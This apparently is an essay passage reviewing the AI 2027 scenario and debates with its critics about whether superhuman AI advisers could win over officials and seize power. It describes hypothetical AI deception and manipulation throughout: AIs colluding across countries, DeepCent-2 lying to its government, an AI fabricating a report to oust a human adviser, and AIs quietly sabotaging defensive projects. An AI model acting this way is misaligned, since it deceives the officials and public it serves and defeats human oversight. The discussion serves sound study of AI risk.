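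Control of information matters most in winning over officials. A human lobbyist has competitors, and an official who doubts a claim can ask somebody else. Agent-5's users can't easily do this, because the AIs that are supposed to check it are either obsolete or, in Agent-4's case, on its side. No equally capable opponent is available to argue against it. The British experiments give this some support, since models did best by presenting many facts that people had little chance to check. But participants had only nine minutes, while a senator has more time, as well as staff and political opponents who can challenge the AI's claims.

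### The slowdown ending

The other ending begins when the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Two of its ten members have changed sides, partly because of public pressure and partly because members fear misalignment themselves. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work. Because the copies can no longer agree on a story, they contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Agent-4 is as persuasive as it was in the race ending, but it no longer controls what people can find out.

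OpenBrain then builds a new series of models, beginning with one whose reasoning people can read. By early 2028 these models are aligned, and the danger now comes from the people who control them. In an appendix on power grabs, Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe how such a person could keep the best political advice from competitors, or have the AI give them subtly bad advice. To guard against this, the committee lets all its members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of every member's conversations with the models, so that nobody can secretly ask a superintelligence for help plotting against a colleague.

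This rule becomes important during the 2028 presidential election, because the latest model could be the best campaign adviser in the world and committee members support different candidates. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask the model which policies people want, since this also benefits the public. Others reply that the public would also benefit if the government's opponents could ask. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because news of an unfair arrangement might leak.

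These safeguards protect powerful people from one another but do much less for the public. The Vice President goes from trailing badly to leading by five points, helped by a peace deal with China that OpenBrain's AI negotiated. The challenger gets equal campaign advice but has no comparable achievement. In May 2028, OpenBrain also releases a superhuman model with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. The model fits Kokotajlo's 2020 definition of a persuasion tool, and it appears in the more hopeful of the two endings. AI 2027 also leaves open whether people may use AI to convert their neighbours to an ideology or make sure that their children never lose their faith.

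China's leaders, meanwhile, go through something close to what American leaders do in the race ending. Afraid of falling behind, they let DeepCent adopt a quick alignment method that seems good enough to everyone present, but it fails. By June 2028 their AI, DeepCent-2, is advising the government and working inside the military, and it has produced a great deal of evidence that it can be trusted. American diplomats warn that it is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese reasonably suspect a trick. They agree only to run American-designed tests themselves, using older models, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. DeepCent-2 then secretly makes a deal with the American AI and tells its own government that the two have negotiated an ordinary peace treaty. Around 2030, when pro-democracy protests break out in China, the government's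 own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and the government falls.

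## Would officials hand over power? The dispute about the scenario

Critics of AI 2027 doubt that its AI adviser would go unopposed, and they disagree about how much even a brilliant adviser could influence a government.

### Whether officials would have AI help of their own

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My response to AI 2027* three months after the scenario came out. Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were. He finds this inconsistent because medicine in the scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that other people in a world that advanced would have much better defences too. Most of his post concerns physical and digital defences, such as air filters that slow the spread of a bioweapon and software with far fewer bugs. These would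 do little good if an AI had convinced people that they didn't need to defend themselves, so he also has to address persuasion.

Buterin proposes a more fragmented internet and, above all, AIs that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. An early example is a Taiwanese phone app that checks links and rumours. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a "slightly less" superintelligent analyzer. Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools would be very hard in the time the scenario allows. But the important decisions in AI 2027 all fall within one election cycle, so he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make them. In his experience, many of these people already consult several AIs. This would give the officials in AI 2027 another source of advice, which is what they most lack.

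Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted much of this. He agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that building a single dominant AI is not the only path. But he said that in the scenario nobody could supply the analyzer. No rival company has an AI that is both nearly as capable as OpenBrain's and trustworthy. DeepCent's AI might be capable enough, but it is misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyzer anyway. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, a few pages long and running to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the analyzers, because nobody has the technical ability until 2028, and by then OpenBrain and Agent-5 may already be undermining anyone who tries.

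A missing story doesn't show that a plan would fail, but the challenge turns a general hope about defence into a question of timing, and the scenario's assumptions about timing count against Buterin's proposal. According to Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the scenario assumes that the leading companies' models are a year or two ahead of the best open ones and that the leap to superintelligence takes only a year or two. When the leaders pass the human level, open models are therefore only somewhat better than the best models of 2025. An official's private analyzer would be far behind Agent-5. It might still catch an invented statistic, but it would be much less help against an adviser that tells the truth selectively, as Agent-5 mostly does. If progress is slower or the gap between companies is smaller, Buterin's proposal looks much better.

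Even if a defence is possible, it may not get built. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before these became a problem. The AI researcher Tom Davidson was more hopeful that OpenBrain's staff would want defences, since they don't want to die, and he suggested a way to stop their own AI from sabotaging the work. The company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising projects and have human experts draw up a separate list, and it would be a warning sign if only the humans had found a great idea.

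Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on the warning, and compared the AI to OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, he argued, they would be pioneering better ways to govern the company and lobbying to make them compulsory. They aren't, but the public doesn't conclude that they are villains, because people disagree about what the company should do. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, answered that a company has far more power over its own AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if all of OpenBrain distrusted the AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few junior employees who were worried.

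His reply to Buterin therefore depends on the leaders' trust, which the scenario establishes in late 2027 with one 6–4 vote. Kokotajlo expects that after the vote, the leaders will see whatever happens as confirmation that they were right.

### How much skill the AI would need

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans, particularly teams of humans, at persuading people to act against their own interest. This prediction seems to count against AI 2027. They also point out that participants in experiments usually lose little or nothing by agreeing with a chatbot.

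AI has since beaten elite human debaters at lower-stakes persuasion. In research that Import AI (2026) describes, it outdid them by 4.1 percentage points even after they had been coached. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, so they concluded that it probably came from how fast the AI produced text. Agent-5 would have this advantage too, but winning people over in a debate doesn't show that an AI could talk a senator into giving up power.

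Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right, most of the plot of AI 2027 would be unaffected, because its officials believe at each step that they are acting in their own interest. The prediction applies more directly to a scenario in which an AI talks people into something they can see is bad for them.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI could take power with the skill of past human dictators. The post grew out of a debate with a friend of the author's, who thought there was something like an efficient market for power. The friend argued that a society, unlike hacked software, notices strange events and pushes back. The author replied that Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler had still taken over countries. An AI could back several ambitious people at once, drop those who fail and wait for a crisis, which AI might itself cause by putting people out of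 work. The heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and to be fond of what they helped make. An AI could then use such a company to hide spyware in the code that the company's models write for everybody else.

Dictators show that a few people can seize a state by political means, but these examples leave out everyone who tried and failed. The author admits that most who try fail, and relies on the AI's ability to make many attempts. However, each failed attempt gives society a chance to notice and respond, as the friend pointed out. Agent-5 avoids this problem by mostly obeying the rules until nobody can switch it off.

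The post's readers disagreed about how soon an AI would become so persuasive. One argued that evolution has shaped humans to persuade each other but hardly at all to do mathematics, so AI should surpass us in mathematics long before persuasion. Another thought that even without being a mastermind, a likeable AI could bring together a handful of people with different skills who would never otherwise have cooperated, and who would trust one another because they all trusted the AI.

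Alexander "weakly" predicts that persuasion far beyond the human level is possible. He argues that charisma seems to follow a bell curve, with a few people such as Bill Clinton far out at the end. If humans were close to a natural limit, many charismatic people would be bunched up against it, just as many runners would share the top speed if nobody could run faster than 15 miles an hour. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the level of the most charismatic human. This is a good reason to expect that somewhat more charisma than Clinton's is possible. But persuasion, unlike running, requires someone else's consent, and the curve doesn't show how much more a listener would concede to someone twice as charming. Alexander repeats the point made in AI 2027 that the plot hardly depends on superpersuasion.

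### Human experts and AI advisers

Governments have always taken advice from people who know more than they do and have their own agendas. An exchange under *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, concerns whether an AI adviser would be any worse. The post's author has run tabletop exercises in which participants play through a world like that of AI 2027. Participants must decide how persuasive the AIs are once AI does every remote job better than humans and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. The author thinks most of them guess too low because they picture a salesman.

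The post instead describes a busy politician whose AI wants to get rid of a longtime human adviser. The AI says the adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work lately, and the AI fabricates a think-tank report that finds the adviser's foreign policy advice consistently bad. When the politician asks for arguments in the adviser's defense, the AI gives the weakest ones it can find. The politician also remembers that ignoring the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill led to $40 million of emergency repairs. The politician has no obvious reason to be more suspicious of the claim about the adviser than of all the surprising things the AI got right.

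Human colleagues might try to correct the politician, but the AI also summarises the news and decides which messages deserve attention. A second AI could expose the lie if doing so suited its goals and it was in a position to. Even then, the politician might treat the dispute as an ordinary mistake or pick one AI to trust. Buterin's analyzer faces the same problem. An official who stops trusting AI altogether becomes slower and loses to competitors who still use it, as happens in AI 2027.

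One unconvinced commenter wrote that human technical advisers are often "quite misaligned" too, because they exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. They have real influence, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but this hasn't destroyed any democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause problems of about the same size, unless decision-makers could no longer understand the issues even with help from advisers who disagree with one another. The commenter also thought developers probably wouldn't let their models speak freely on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned, and asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that a human adviser could not.

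The author replied that persuasive talent matters less than a visible record of success and control over what people see. A human expert has trouble influencing many decision-makers at once, and they still do most of the work of judging whether the advice is true and what the expert stands to gain. A strong AI would be their assistant as well as their adviser, and would take over part of that judgment. The author suggested that many smaller decisions, such as dismissing a particular adviser, might add up, and had no single catastrophic decision in mind.

 

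The two ended up closer than they had seemed. The commenter had been thinking of AIs around the level of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and agreed that with something between Agent-4 and Agent-5, the temptation to defer on every question of strategy would be big. The commenter still objected that "persuasion" is the wrong word for this. That seems right, and it also explains why we can learn so little about officials from experiments with debaters. Someone who defers to an adviser has stopped weighing the arguments, so their quality hardly matters.

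The post's evidence that governments are heading this way is anecdotal. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and an American general said that he and "Chat" had become close. A reader added a British case in which police banned an Israeli football club's fans from a match, citing an earlier visit by the club that an AI had made up. The local police chief resigned over it. Officials evidently sometimes accept what an AI tells them without checking. The error in the British case was discovered, but no AI was trying to hide it.

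### How far political skill reaches

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a scenario developed with the AI Futures Project, describes a more ambitious use of political skill. In it, alignment works, but nobody can reliably check an AI's goals. OpenBrain's CEO has a copy of Agent-3 secretly train the company's later models to be loyal to him. These models talk members of the Oversight Committee out of seizing power for themselves and help persuade the government to merge the rival AI projects into OpenBrain's. Agent-5 writes speeches for everyone and advises them, but does both better for the CEO, and it slightly promotes good news about him on social media. An ally wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The AI Futures Project team put the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming no AI takes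 over first.

The AI here does what its owner wants, so it is a persuasion tool in the sense Kokotajlo used in 2020. It persuades the public as well as officials, but with far more skill than his 2020 argument required.

A sceptical reader doubted that such gentle nudges could multiply the CEO's odds of success by more than ten (a Bayes factor of ten). A tenfold increase in the odds would lift a 1% chance to about 9%, so the CEO would still probably fail. The reader compared Agent-5's influence to TikTok's a few years earlier, and didn't believe TikTok could have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power. The reader also thought it was hard to shift the balance of power greatly without the losers noticing. Another commenter saw plenty of research on nudging large groups of people, but no evidence that an AI could get particular individuals to do particular things.

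One reply compared Agent-5 to an army of robots. A single robot would have to be vastly superhuman to defeat the US Army, but a million robots that were merely expert fighters might manage it. Kastner had imagined an AI that was superhuman at politics, but thought the skill of the best humans might be enough if the AI also knew what every important person wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. The comparison is only partly convincing. Soldiers can't escape a larger army by noticing it, but people might resist manipulation if they notice it, and manipulation on a large scale is easier to notice than a few quiet conversations.

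The sceptic changed position after another reader pointed out that AI 2027 rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics. The sceptic thought that much skill made the CEO's plan more likely than not to succeed. But AI 2027's example of such skill had seemed mild by comparison, because the AI only has to keep the race going after China offers large concessions. The sceptic put the chance of the race continuing despite such an offer at more than 10%, even without AI manipulation.

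Multiplying the odds by the same factor of ten changes the probability much more when a decision is already close. It raises a 10% chance to about 53% and an even chance to about 91%. The sceptic's doubts about modest political skill are therefore a serious problem for Kastner's story, in which a long shot has to win. They are a much smaller problem for AI 2027, in which the committee is split 6–4 and the President already wants to stay ahead. Another commenter added that an AI working inside a company could influence such decisions without arguing, by biasing the experiments the company relies on.

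### What Plan A would change

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario about what governments should do instead. It presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become dictator at home, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in "internal political struggles".

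Plan A's protection against this is close to what Buterin wanted. AI companies publish nearly everything about their research, and the slower pace lets others catch up, so several companies in different countries have equally good AIs. Kokotajlo compares the result to food with a list of ingredients on the label. Customers can see what values a company has put into its AI and can buy a different AI, which makes it hard for any company to manipulate an election. Kokotajlo had told Buterin that nobody could build a trustworthy rival in time, but Plan A allows more time to build one.

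Having several AIs doesn't help if they join forces, as the American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027. In the discussion of Buterin's post, Finnveden warned that if all the leading AIs were misaligned, they might overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson replied that humans could also make the AIs offers, backed by law, and that a single AI that accepted could inform on the rest. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough. He also thought that once AIs passed some level of ability, people would probably be unable to judge their arguments about which of them was misaligned. Plan A aims to keep AIs below that level for years. It pauses development when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, keeps them in guarded data centres and has AIs from other companies and countries monitor them.

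The plan also depends on officials listening to AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI forecasters would advise voters, politicians and the media, and their convincing predictions would create the political will for large reforms. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* makes a related case for showing governments and AI companies as early as possible what such advice can do, so that they start investing in it. Good forecasts would help officials make better decisions, but would also lead them to trust AI because it had been right before. Agent-5 wins officials over in the same way. Plan A's safeguards make that trust safer, but officials would still have to know whether the safeguards were working.

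In Plan A, governments hand over some of their power around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Elected leaders and China's rulers continue to make policy, but AIs get the final say over nuclear weapons and can refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Plan A puts the chance of this plan, or something like it, happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen.
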